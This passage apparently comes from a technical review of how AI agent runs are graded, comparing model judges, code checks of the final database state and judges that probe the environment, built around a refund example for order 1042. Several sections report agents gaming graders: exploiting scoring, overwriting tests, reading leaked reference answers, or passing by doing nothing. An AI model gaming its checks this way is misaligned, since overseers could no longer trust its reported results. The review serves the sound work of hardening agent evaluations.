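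The system still relies on a judge to decide whether each case passes in tasks with free-form output, so the judge's errors affect the pass rate that controls the final decision. A change that exploits the judge's bias toward certain wording could pass every check in code. The evidence also comes from one developer's systems, with 9 to 100 cases per set and mostly single runs, and includes no comparison with the same system without the checks. It shows that these failures happen, but not how often to expect them elsewhere.

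Cheating can fall even when agents are selected by score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's software and selects versions by a numerical grade. The agents optimised one signal, and the researchers used a separate one to select between versions. They measured how often the agents exploited the scoring on 38 combinations of task and context not used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for a later one. The rate for an agent designed by people was also 39%. The drop from 55% to 32% corresponds to only about nine cases, and the paper does not identify which changes caused it.

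### Training on judges or on rules

*SeekJudge* (2026) compares a judge's reward with rewards from rule-based checks. The researchers trained agents that operate computers in three domains, starting from two models. Within each domain, they used the same GRPO training and changed only the reward. On average, agents trained on SeekJudge's reward had a test success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained on the environments' own rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points. These success rates are averaged over evaluations run every 15 training steps, so they reflect how quickly the agents learned as well as how good they became.

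Agents trained on the rules did best on the training tasks, where the same rules measured success. They may have adapted to details of the rules that matter less on new tasks, but the comparison does not prove this. SeekJudge's reward was also more detailed than the rules' verdicts, so the 3.3 points do not show what an agent gains or loses when its reward comes from the transcript instead of the environment state. Isolating that effect would require two rewards with the same scale and level of detail, one based on the transcript and the other on the environment state, and a check of the final state that neither reward used.

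A judge that agrees more often with correct verdicts may not train a better agent. It might have one weakness that the agent learns to exploit, while a judge that makes more errors could be safer if those errors are successful attempts marked as failures, which only slow the agent's learning. *Veritas* (2026), which automatically writes verifiers for agent tasks, agrees with official verdicts more often than seven general-purpose alternatives on four benchmarks. Its developers have not yet tested whether agents trained with its verifiers improve more. Dai and colleagues tested ProRe's verdicts for choosing between attempts, but left training with them to future work.

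## Checking the final state with code

A state check reads the records that decide the verdict, so its accuracy is not limited by what the transcript shows. It gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same database, and an agent cannot improve its result by rewording its closing message. The weak point is the list of conditions to check, which someone has to write in advance.

### Snapshot, run, compare

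The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Restore the environment to a known starting state and copy the tables and files that matter.
2. Run the agent.
3. Stop the agent, let any pending jobs finish, and make a second copy.
4. Compute the difference between the copies.
5. Test the difference for changes that must be there and for changes that must not.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this to 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Every record has a *primary key*, an identifier that stays the same when other fields change, such as an order number. A record counts as added if its key appears only in the second copy, as deleted if only in the first, and as modified if it appears in both with different contents. Each requirement specifies the kind of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match. A run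 fails if it makes any change not covered by a requirement, unless that change affects only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update.

Let $\Delta$ be the set of all changes, $R$ the changes that the task requires, and $P$ the changes that the author permits without requiring them. The run passes if

$$R \subseteq \Delta \subseteq R \cup P.$$

The left half means that the agent did everything it had to do, and the right half means that nothing else happened. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, tests only the left half on the database so that harmless extra operations don't fail a run, but harmful extra changes pass this test too. AgentSkiller separately compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, which can catch some of the harmful changes. This comparison would not catch the error in state B, because the agent made the right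 call for order 1042 and the tool then cancelled order 1043.

Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own copy of the database, so every change comes from the agent or from the software's response to it. In a live shop, other customers place orders between the snapshots taken before and after the run, and a strict check would count those orders as the agent's changes. The developer can instead run the agent on a test copy, or compare only the records of the customer the agent is serving, though the check will then miss damage elsewhere.

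### The checks for order 1042

| Record | Rule | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | status changes from "pending" to "cancelled" | pass | pass |
| Refunds | exactly one new refund for 1042: €80 to the card ending 4417, marked "pending" or "paid" | pass | fail |
| Order 1043 | no field changes | pass | fail |
| Everything else | no changes except stock counts, the audit log and update times | pass | pass |

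The second rule accepts a refund still marked "pending" because the shop's policy allows 5 to 7 business days for card refunds. A rule that required "paid" would fail every correct card refund on the day of the run. The check therefore confirms only the instruction to pay, which the payment service could still reject. Checking again after seven business days would show how often that happens but would delay the score. The words "exactly one" catch an agent that calls the refund tool twice.

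The last rule requires the most knowledge of the software. For example, cancelling an order probably also returns the goods to stock and adds a line to the audit log. If whoever writes the check forgets either of these changes, the check will fail every correct run.

The conditions also depend on the starting state. If the card has expired, no action by the agent can send €80 to it, so every run fails the second rule. Those failures correctly show that the customer didn't get what they requested, but they are little evidence of the agent's skill. A developer who wants to measure skill needs another rule for that starting state, such as requiring the agent to leave the order unchanged and explain the problem.

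### How established benchmarks score a run

τ-bench compares the final database with a goal database, which a program produces by carrying out a reference list of actions. Pysklo and colleagues describe this as a check of the target state alone. However, Yao and colleagues compare the complete databases, so a cancelled order 1043 would also fail the run. The author does not have to list forbidden changes, but each task can have only one acceptable final database. In τ²-bench, the scoring program can also look for expected tool calls, and each task declares which tests count, as *Veritas* explains.

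*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a goal database in 507 business cases, including changes to travel bookings with fees and refunds. The agent may take any route and recover from failed calls. The comparison reports differences field by field and catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated records.

A phone or a PC has no single database to compare, so AndroidWorld and OSWorld check each task with its own script. An OSWorld script has a *getter*, which fetches a piece of the final state such as a file or a setting, and a *metric*, which compares it with the expected value. This works for almost any application, but it misses damage to anything the getter does not fetch. *LegacyWorld* (2026) adds snapshots to this kind of test. Its agents operate old desktop programs, including software for dental practices, and its checks accept only the intended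 changes to patient records.

AppWorld has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday applications, such as a shop, an email account and a payment service. According to *ProST* (2025), which trains agents on AppWorld, each task has several hand-written assertions that test the final database. AppWorld also has tests for unwanted changes, so an agent that makes the right payment but damages something else fails.

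Some benchmarks only appear to check the state. MedAgentBench tests agents that work with medical records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that one of its write actions reports success to the agent although no record changes, and that the grader scores the message. The maintainers left out the write deliberately and documented this, but the agent still receives a false report. A developer can rule out this problem by calling each write tool once in a test copy and confirming that the record changed.

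### What the checks cost to write

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, has a separate scoring program for each task. Veritas counts about 43,000 lines of code in 82 of these programs, an average of more than 500 lines each. Reviewing tests takes further work. Before the release of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks scored by tests, 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks. They flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and 68% of the tasks were discarded overall. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the released set still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

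Models can do some of this work. Pysklo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro write tasks, starting data and requirements, and people then confirmed that each task could be done. Veritas uses a model for all of the writing, which took about 1.7 million input tokens per τ²-bench task, most of them cached. Its checks agreed with the official verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve more complex environments, kappa was 0.47, and the checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

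Model-written checks tend to reject correct work because the model has to guess rules it hasn't seen. In one τ²-bench task, a silver member of an airline's loyalty scheme books a basic-economy flight with her free baggage allowance. The model writing the check could not see the airline's policy, so it looked through existing reservations, found none in basic economy with a bag, and concluded that the allowance was zero, although the policy allows one bag. The check rejected a correct booking because the database recorded what earlier travellers had booked instead of what they were entitled to. The same tool and model wrote a correct check once they had access to a library of airline rules.

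### OpenComputer

*OpenComputer* reduces the work by writing one verifier for each application instead of one script for each task. It covers 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. For each application, a coding agent lists where the software keeps its state and finds a reliable way to read it, which may be through a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's programming interface, a database with the user's profile, or the saved file itself. The agent then writes about 18 commands per application that return this state in a fixed format. Each task combines about seven checks, most of which can reuse existing commands.

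Each verifier has a written test plan covering runs that should pass, runs that should fail, and conditions such as a missing file or a closed application. The tests use the real application, and any command that fails them goes back for repair. An agent then does about 15 fairly easy tasks per application. The verifier and a model judge both assess each finished run, and their verdicts are compared to find conditions on which they disagree. If the verifier is at fault, the system may change the verifier's code or documentation, but not the recorded run or the expected outcome.

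The verifier and the judge disagreed at least once in 159 of 450 such trial runs, and the system attributed 76 cases to errors in the verifier. It repaired 68 of them, 47 in the first round. In one case, the agent had correctly tagged and rated three pictures in darktable, a program for managing photos, but the verifier looked for the tags in the wrong database file. The query failed, and the verifier recorded four satisfied conditions as unmet. This fault would have been much easier to find if the verifier had reported the failed query as an error instead of as unmet conditions.

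The procedure finds an error only when the verifier and the judge disagree. If both accept a bad run, nothing prompts a repair.

The researchers then compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 completed runs, using the same checklist for each. The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs (94%, 95% interval 88% to 97%), and the judge agreed on 95 (79%, 95% interval 71% to 86%). The gap was smaller on individual conditions, where the code agreed 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. It is wider for whole runs because a task has about seven conditions and a single wrong one can reverse the verdict.

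The judge missed errors that were tiny on the screen. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed two words into a single cell instead of two adjacent ones. The screenshot looked nearly right, but the workbook file showed which cell held which text. The judge also did worse on terminal work, where the evidence needed to judge the result is often not visible.

The comparison is limited as evidence about state checks in general, for three reasons. Before the repairs, the code's verdicts matched people's 85.2% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than the judge's did, so a first draft of a state check may offer little advantage. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that code could not check. Finally, the people assessed recorded runs, so they may have mislabelled some whose outcome was not visible.

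Code is also more consistent than a model judge. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, applies a model judge to all 500 of its tasks. Veritas tested this judge with sampling randomness switched off and found that it changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given identical input. The judge also misapplied its numerical tolerance, which code would apply exactly. Its prompt allowed numbers to be off by 5%, but it rejected values 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values 6% off on 40.

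### Answers from permitted evidence

A correct final state does not show that the agent reached it properly. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests this for agents that answer questions from company records. In one example, the agent is asked whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent that answers "yes" because of a report dated 12 March may be right about the customer, but the employee could not have seen that report yet. Flynt calls such an answer "state-invalid correct".

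The scoring program compares the log of the agent's searches and opened documents with a written contract. The contract specifies which sources the person in question could open, up to what date, and where the agent has to look before claiming that something does not exist. A program drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. The score depends on both the answer and how valid the agent's route to it was. For claims that something does not exist, the route counts for 70% of the score.

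In one case, two model judges scored a plausible response at 0.85 or higher, while GroundEval gave it 0.000 because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. This is only one case, and Flynt says a judge cannot verify access rights and dates unless it also receives the rules in a checkable form. The shop could similarly require the agent to open the refund record before telling the customer that everything is done. The agent didn't open it, so it would fail in state A as well, where its statement happened to be true.

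### Correct runs that a check rejects

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten benchmarks and found that seven had scoring methods that did not reliably indicate success. One cause is that the person who wrote the check did not foresee every valid solution. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined a sample of runs that had been scored as failures. OSWorld's checks had wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs, and all 8 had completed the task in a different but valid way. WorkArena's checks of business records had wrongly rejected none of 24. With so few runs, WorkArena's true rate of wrong rejections could still be about 12%. A lower rate than OSWorld's is plausible, though, because a business record has defined fields, while a desktop task can have many acceptable output files.

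The check should test only what the task states and accept every final state that satisfies it. For example, if the customer did not say how to word the reason for cancelling, the check should ignore that field. The people who write the check can find solutions they did not foresee by having several people or agents do the task and reading the runs that the check rejects.

A check can also become wrong after its release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the checks were written. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Using a frozen copy of the website prevents the problem. If a task has to use the live web, someone needs to rerun a known correct solution periodically and withdraw the task if that solution fails.

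### Passing by doing nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, the user requests something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that this affected 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The problem remains in τ²-bench, where Veritas identified 23 airline tasks that give full marks for an empty run.

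For tasks that require a change, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) runs each check before the agent starts as well as after it finishes. If the conditions already hold beforehand, the task needs fixing. This test doesn't help when the right outcome is no change. The task's author then has to require positive evidence of good work from the transcript, for example that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why the change was impossible.

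Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. OpenComputer's reward is the share of checks that pass. Under that rule, an agent that changed nothing in the shop's database would pass the last two checks for order 1042 and receive half the reward. Designers could prevent this by giving credit for unchanged records only once the required changes are in place.

An agent may also pass a check by doing very little. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. One of its attacks makes a database pause and infers hidden data from the delay. The check only looked for the pause command in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated success rates by 32.5%. In Agents' Last Exam, Veritas found a check that searched a statistical script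 for five text patterns. A script could pass with a single line that never ran, and a solution with random survival times passed. Checks like these can be fixed by testing the effect, such as the measured delay or the script's results on data with a known answer.

### Changes outside the checked scope

A check accepts a run that also does damage if it covers only the required changes or reads a summary instead of the records. Another program in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals after a data transfer but never tested which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

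Testing the whole difference between snapshots solves this only if the snapshots cover the whole state. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which improves agents and their checks in alternating rounds, notes that its snapshots of PostgreSQL databases leave out some kinds of objects and parts of large tables. In one of its file-management runs, the first version of the check accepted a result with eleven extra placeholder files, but an outside check rejected it. In a separate run that reached a second round, the new version of the check also tested for extras of this kind. People who write checks can look for such gaps in advance by planting an unwanted change in each part of the environment and seeing whether the check reports it.

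A stricter check requires its author to know more about automatic changes. In business software with hidden workflows, one update can legitimately alter several other records. The author can get a first version of the permitted set $P$ by running the reference solution a few times and listing everything that changes. Someone should read that list, because an automatic change can also be harmful, as with order 1043. No list covers every possible harm, and a judge that reads the state can sometimes catch harms that the fixed checks miss.

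Checking a deletion requires a snapshot taken before the agent starts. In one task from Pysklo and colleagues, the agent must find two copies of a document about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the one in the wrong folder and label the other. A check of the final state alone can confirm that the wrong folder no longer contains the document. It cannot show whether the agent deleted that copy or moved it to a third folder, unless it also searches everywhere else. It also cannot detect that an unrelated file is missing if nobody listed the files beforehand. If the agent did the task correctly, the difference between the snapshots from before and after should show one deleted file with the right key, one modified file and nothing else.

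### Goals that code cannot test

Some goals cannot be written as a condition on the final state. OpenComputer excluded 17 tasks for this reason. For example, code can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes as intended. For 30 of its 507 cases, *One Success Isn't Reliability* adds a written criterion for the agent's final reply, because the database does not show whether the reply met it.

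These shares, about 2% and 6%, are probably much lower than in ordinary office work, since the tasks in both benchmarks were chosen with state checks in mind. The solution is to split the grading, so that code tests the conditions that have an exact answer and a judge assesses only the rest, such as whether the apology to the customer was polite. A run passes if it satisfies both. Without access to the environment, code cannot check even the exact conditions, and a model can only infer the state from recorded evidence.

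### Checks within the agent's reach

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Zhu and colleagues point out that anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Veritas cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a task. The exploit worked because the official tests ran in a container that the agent or its code could modify.

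In CVE-Bench, one attack was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the check only tested whether anything had contacted it. The agent was on the same network, so it could pass by contacting the server itself. The fault was found in trial runs because agents passed this test suspiciously often. Success rates fell by 10% after the developers blocked outside requests to the server.

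The check should therefore run where the agent has no access. The developer stops the agent, copies the final state to a clean machine, and runs the tests there with a fresh copy of the test files. Reference answers, including any left over from earlier runs, also have to stay off the agent's machine. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where agents could read them. For order 1042, the shop's agent should not have permission to write to the audit log or the snapshots.

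### Testing the check itself

Developers can test a state check before any agent runs. Veritas does this with made-up runs whose correct verdict is known in advance.

| Made-up run | For order 1042 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | cancels 1042 and refunds €80 to the card | pass |
| No action | leaves the database as it was | fail |
| Near miss | cancels 1042 but refunds €79 | fail |
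| Equivalent solution | looks up 1043 first, then does the same as the reference | pass |

Veritas also deletes one condition at a time from the check and confirms that at least one made-up run then gets the wrong verdict. If none does, the set of runs is too small to show whether that condition works. Veritas repeats each check three times to find verdicts that vary by chance. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, also lists this flaw.

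For 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks, the scoring gave the right verdict on every made-up run. For another 33, it rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and it caught only about half of the near misses across these tasks. For the remaining 24, all airline tasks, an empty run passed the database comparison. The scoring never rejected an equivalent solution, but those solutions differed from the reference only in harmless ways, such as an extra lookup, so they don't show how it would treat a truly different approach.

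Veritas had a model read the scoring programs of Agents' Last Exam and report suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each report, and 158 of 723 survived. Veritas then built and ran test solutions for 70 of the surviving reports, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Another 31 remained unresolved because the reference solution itself did not get full marks in the test setup, and one test failed to run. The confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks. A fault reported by a model therefore still needs a test to confirm it.

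Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 were about checks that were too lenient and 29 were about checks that were too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* could not have found lenient checks because it examined only failed runs. Leniency does more harm when the verdict serves as a reward, so a developer with time for only one kind of made-up run should choose near misses.

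## Letting the judge probe the environment

A state check works only for tasks that someone has written code to check. A probing judge decides after each run what to look up, so the same judge can assess tasks that have no such code. It can read the same records as a state check, but it has to choose the right ones, find them and interpret them correctly.

### How ProRe reaches a verdict

Dai and colleagues built ProRe to judge agents that operate phones, using two models. A general-purpose model, the *reasoner*, plans the check and gives the verdict. An agent that specialises in operating phone screens, the *evaluator*, collects the evidence. In the main tests, the reasoner was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the evaluator was V-Droid. The procedure has six steps.

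1. The reasoner reads the user's instruction and works out what the phone should show if the task succeeded.
2. It writes a probing task of at most 20 words, or several if the outcome depends on several screens.
3. Once the first agent has finished, the evaluator carries out the probing task, using no more steps than the first agent took.
4. A model turns each of the two runs into short factual claims and lists the steps that support each claim.
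5. The reasoner discards claims that are irrelevant or that describe changes the evaluator itself made.
6. It compares the remaining claims, notes where the two runs agree or conflict, and returns success or failure.

In one test, an agent had to move a note called shy_king_copy.md to a folder called MeetingMinutes. The agent did this in 11 steps, but the cluttered last screen also showed a file named final_shy_king_copy.md, and a passive judge wrongly failed the run. ProRe's evaluator opened the right folder and found the note in five steps.

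Probing can also make up for gaps in the judge's knowledge. Another agent turned on Bluetooth by tapping "Pair new device", but the passive judge did not know that this button switches Bluetooth on. A judge that checks the Bluetooth setting afterwards can see whether it is on without knowing what the button does.

For order 1042, the evaluator would need a login to the shop's order system. In state B, where the refund became store credit and order 1043 disappeared with the merged shipment, the comparison would look like this.

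| Probing task | Claim from the transcript | Claim from the probe | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the status of order 1042? | the tool accepted the cancellation | 1042 is cancelled | confirmed |
| Where did the refund for 1042 go? | the agent requested a refund to the card | €80 went to store credit | contradicted |
| What is the status of order 1043? | the agent left 1043 alone | 1043 is cancelled | contradicted |

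The reasoner would fail this run. In state A, the probe would find that the card ending 4417 received a refund and that order 1043 is pending, so the run would pass. To confirm that no other field of order 1043 changed, the judge would still need a copy of the order from before the run.

The verdict depends heavily on the probing task, and some of Dai and colleagues' published examples are too narrow. One agent had to delete duplicate expenses and keep one copy of each. The probing task is only to check whether the list contains duplicates, so an agent that deleted every copy would also pass. Another agent had to read transactions in a notes app and log some of them in an expense app, but the probing task is to look for the logged transactions in the notes app. The claims from the transcript may still expose such failures if the evidence was on the screen. For order 1042, the equivalent mistake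 would be to leave out the question about order 1043.

### ProRe's accuracy and what it depends on

Across runs by three phone agents, ProRe's verdicts matched the benchmark's own 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best passive judge. The average F1 score for finding successes rose from 63.6 to 83.0. Most of that increase came from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which succeeded on only 7.9% of its tasks, or about nine of AndroidWorld's 116. F1 rose from 20.0 to 66.7 on its runs, but only from 91.0 to 93.4 on V-Droid's. Accuracy rose less on two other phone benchmarks, by 1.5 points on AndroidLab and 3.0 on MobileAgentBench. In pilot tests on PCs, ProRe judged 92 of 100 desktop tasks and 43 of 46 browser tasks correctly, compared with 88 and 40 for the best passive judges.

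According to Dai et al., the improvement occurs because checking a result is usually easier than producing it. A probe only has to reach the right page, whereas the original task may require a long series of edits without a mistake. On AndroidWorld, V-Droid completed 66.7% of the probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, but only 53.6% of the original tasks, in an average of 14.7 steps. The gap was widest on AndroidLab, where it completed 65.9% of the probing tasks and 27.5% of the original ones, though about a third of the probes still failed on both AndroidWorld and AndroidLab.

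They then added ProRe's components one at a time. The error columns below give shares of all runs, so the numbers are lower than the false-pass and false-fail rates in earlier sections.

| Version | Accuracy | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probing with a generic question | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Probing with a planned task | 91.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
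| Planned task and comparison of claims | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The same, with repeated rounds of probing | 94.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

In the second version, the evaluator only had to identify the key states that would show whether the task was complete. This barely changed the accuracy but did change the mix of errors. When the results are converted to rates, the judge passed about 6% of failures instead of 16%, and rejected about 15% of successes instead of 6%. This is probably because the reasoner concluded that the task had failed when the evaluator didn't find the evidence.

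In about 116 runs, comparing claims reduced false fails from eight to four but raised false passes from two to four. These counts are so small that the last three versions could easily rank differently on another sample. The share of successes passed minus the share of failures passed, which determines the strength of a training signal, rose from 0.77 without probing to 0.90 in the last version.

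The choice of models mattered as much as the design. Accuracy dropped from 93.1% to 87.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reasoner, to 86.2% with GPT-5, and to 85.0% with GPT-4o. All three are below the 88.8% of the version without probing, although that version presumably used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the evaluator had a similar effect. Accuracy was higher with V-Droid, which has 8 billion parameters, than with a general phone agent based on GPT-5 (90.5%), and it fell to 85.7% with the small model Qwen3-VL-4B. A developer who has only a weak evaluator may therefore do better without one.

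ProRe costs about $0.06 per task, compared with $0.01 to $0.02 for the passive judges. Dai and colleagues argue that savings in training cover the extra cost, because fewer agent runs are wasted. They estimate that collecting 1,000 correctly identified successes would cost $1,749 with ProRe and $1,767 with the best passive judge. The difference is only 1%, and the calculation uses overall accuracy where it should use the share of successes that the judge accepts. In the table above, the version without probing and the version that compares claims both correctly accepted 49.1% of all runs, so probing would have saved no runs there. It would have produced a cleaner training set, with successes making up 94% of accepted runs instead of 86%.

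### The same model with and without tools

ProRe's main results compare it with judges that use different prompts and methods. *AJ-Bench* isolates the effect of access by having the same model judge the same runs with and without tools. It contains 155 tasks and 516 runs. For tasks involving files, a Postgres database, or office documents on a desktop, a program repeats the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge can inspect. For search tasks, where the agent has compiled an answer from the web, the judge can open the pages the answer cites.

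Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3, about 13 points each. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for Postgres, at 2 and 6. But F1 can make a judge look better than it is. The published error rates imply that 47 of the 100 Postgres runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would score 64, compared with GPT-5 mini's 67 with full access to the database.

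The error rates for DeepSeek show more clearly what access changed.

| Tasks | Failures passed, without tools | With tools | Successes rejected, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Postgres | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| In-depth web searches | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |

With tools, DeepSeek accepted many more of the successful runs. But it still passed about half of the failures in the file and database tasks, and it passed more failures on in-depth searches than it had without tools. Tools improved its F1 on every type of task, but a judge that passes this many failures would still be a risky source of reward. In ProRe, by contrast, probing had mainly reduced false passes, so a developer can't predict from one system which type of error probing will reduce in another.

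Missing evidence explains few of the remaining errors. In its mistakes on the Postgres tasks, DeepSeek misread a tool's output about 48% of the time, drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence about 42% of the time, and failed to call a necessary tool only about 6% of the time. In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, found seven pairs of duplicates, and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but decided that the agent's reading was "defensible". The run had failed, because the task's own test requires every copy to move.

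Another error came from the software around the judge. An agent should have renamed a file to answer.html but never did. The judge looked for the file and wrote that it did not exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before its final answer or that the program picked up an earlier answer. A developer should treat a missing or malformed verdict as an error and run the judge again.

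A strong model without tools can beat a weaker one with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the transcript alone, above GPT-5 mini's 72.4 with tools but slightly below DeepSeek's 77.3 with tools. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek scored about the same with its reasoning mode on or off. Allowing more rounds of interaction did help on the task types tested, mostly when the limit had been very low.

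The program that runs the judge's loop also affected the results. When the researchers replaced theirs with ReAct, a common design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, DeepSeek's score on presentations rose from 83.1 to 95.2, while GPT-5 mini's fell from 76.3 to 64.9. The presentation set has only 42 runs, so large changes there are not surprising. On broad web searches, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 with ReAct and tools, below the 60.8 it scored without tools.

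Four more models took a portion of the test: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. Tools raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and doubled GLM-4.7's score on presentations from 40 to 80. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks dropped from 69.8 to 62.7.

### Setting conditions first

The most recent models appear in the work of Shi and colleagues, whose Interactive Reward Agent judges runs on an Ubuntu desktop. Once it has drafted its list of success conditions, it chooses a tool for each one, reads the result, and tries another source if the answer is unclear. System tools read files, settings and command output, application tools open documents and check their contents, and interface tools click through windows. The judge sets $y_i = 1$ for condition $i$ only if it found explicit evidence that the condition holds, and otherwise sets $y_i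 = 0$. With $N$ conditions, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

and a run counts as a success if $r$ is greater than 0.8. With up to five conditions, a run has to meet all of them. With six or more, it can miss one and still pass, since 5/6 is about 0.83. That would be a poor rule for a shop where the missed condition could be the cancellation of someone's other order.

The results below compare the probing judges with the best passive judge, which comes from the training system DistRL, on the 321 runs in the paper's benchmark.

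| Judge | Accuracy | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL, passive | 78.8% | 6% | 35% |
| Probing, Qwen3.6-35B | 85.0% | 10% | 20% |
| Probing, GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 5% | 24% |
| Probing, GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 5% | 22% |

The same models reached between 76.3% and 78.8% when they saw only the two screenshots, so newer models without access to the environment did no better than the older passive method. Nearly all of the improvement came from correctly passing more of the successful runs. In one run, an agent had updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values. GPT-5.5 judged the run a failure when it saw only the screenshots and a success after it read the file.

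Shi and colleagues may overstate their judge's accuracy because they labelled each run by running the task's official script *after* the judge had inspected the environment. The passive judges faced 171 successes, but only 152 remained after GPT-5.5 had probed. Shi and colleagues note that a judge can alter what it inspects, though differences between replays could explain part of the drop. If the judge breaks a correct result and then reports a failure, this method counts the verdict as correct. If the judge had rejected all 19 of the missing successes, its accuracy against the outcomes before probing would be about 81% instead of 86.9%, which would remove most of its lead. Running the script both before and after the judge's inspection would show how often this happens.

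The remaining errors mostly came from the conditions. Some were too literal or had the wrong level of detail, and others left out the requirement that a change be saved. Searching the environment better would not fix these errors, because the judge was checking for the wrong thing. On 100 model-generated tasks, the judge agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also trained agents on the judge's verdicts. An agent trained on OSWorld tasks with rewards from the official scripts reached a success rate of 34.9%. One trained on the same tasks with the probing judge's rewards reached 34.0%, and one trained with the judge's rewards on generated tasks that had no scripts reached 33.5%. These results are evidence that such a judge can replace hand-written checks. The researchers didn't train an agent on a passive judge's verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probing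 contributed.

Probing used many more tokens than judging screenshots. GPT-5.5 used about 3,000 tokens to judge two screenshots and a median of 14,900 to probe, but a few runs used so many tokens that the mean for probing was 59,500. Qwen3.6 took more than twice as many steps as the GPT models and used a mean of about 139,000 tokens.

### Probing only when the transcript is unclear

*Agentic Reward Modeling* describes VAGEN, a system that tries to avoid unnecessary probing. The judge starts with the instruction, the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent saw and did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning, which may be wrong. If this evidence is enough for a verdict, the judge stops. If not, it retrieves earlier screenshots from the run. Only if those are also inconclusive does it check the live machine, by running shell commands or Python code or by operating the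 interface. On phones it can only operate the interface, because the usual test setup has no command line. Each verdict comes with a confidence rating of low, medium or high.

The researchers tested whether checking is easier than doing by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 both roles. As an agent, it completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, in an average of 28.5 steps. As a judge, it was right in 83.1% of cases and took an average of 17.4 steps. On AndroidWorld, it scored 62.1% as an agent and 93.1% as a judge. The agent and judge percentages are not directly comparable, because a judge that guesses between two verdicts can be right half the time, while an agent that acts at random completes almost nothing. ProRe's comparison is more informative, since both of its figures measure how often an agent reaches a goal on the phone.

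Stopping early is risky when the transcript looks complete. For order 1042, the judge could reasonably accept the clean transcript as clear evidence and stop before finding the store credit. To prevent this, the developer can use the two-states test to find the conditions that the transcript cannot settle, and require a probe for each one, however clear the transcript seems.

### Agentic judges with nothing to probe

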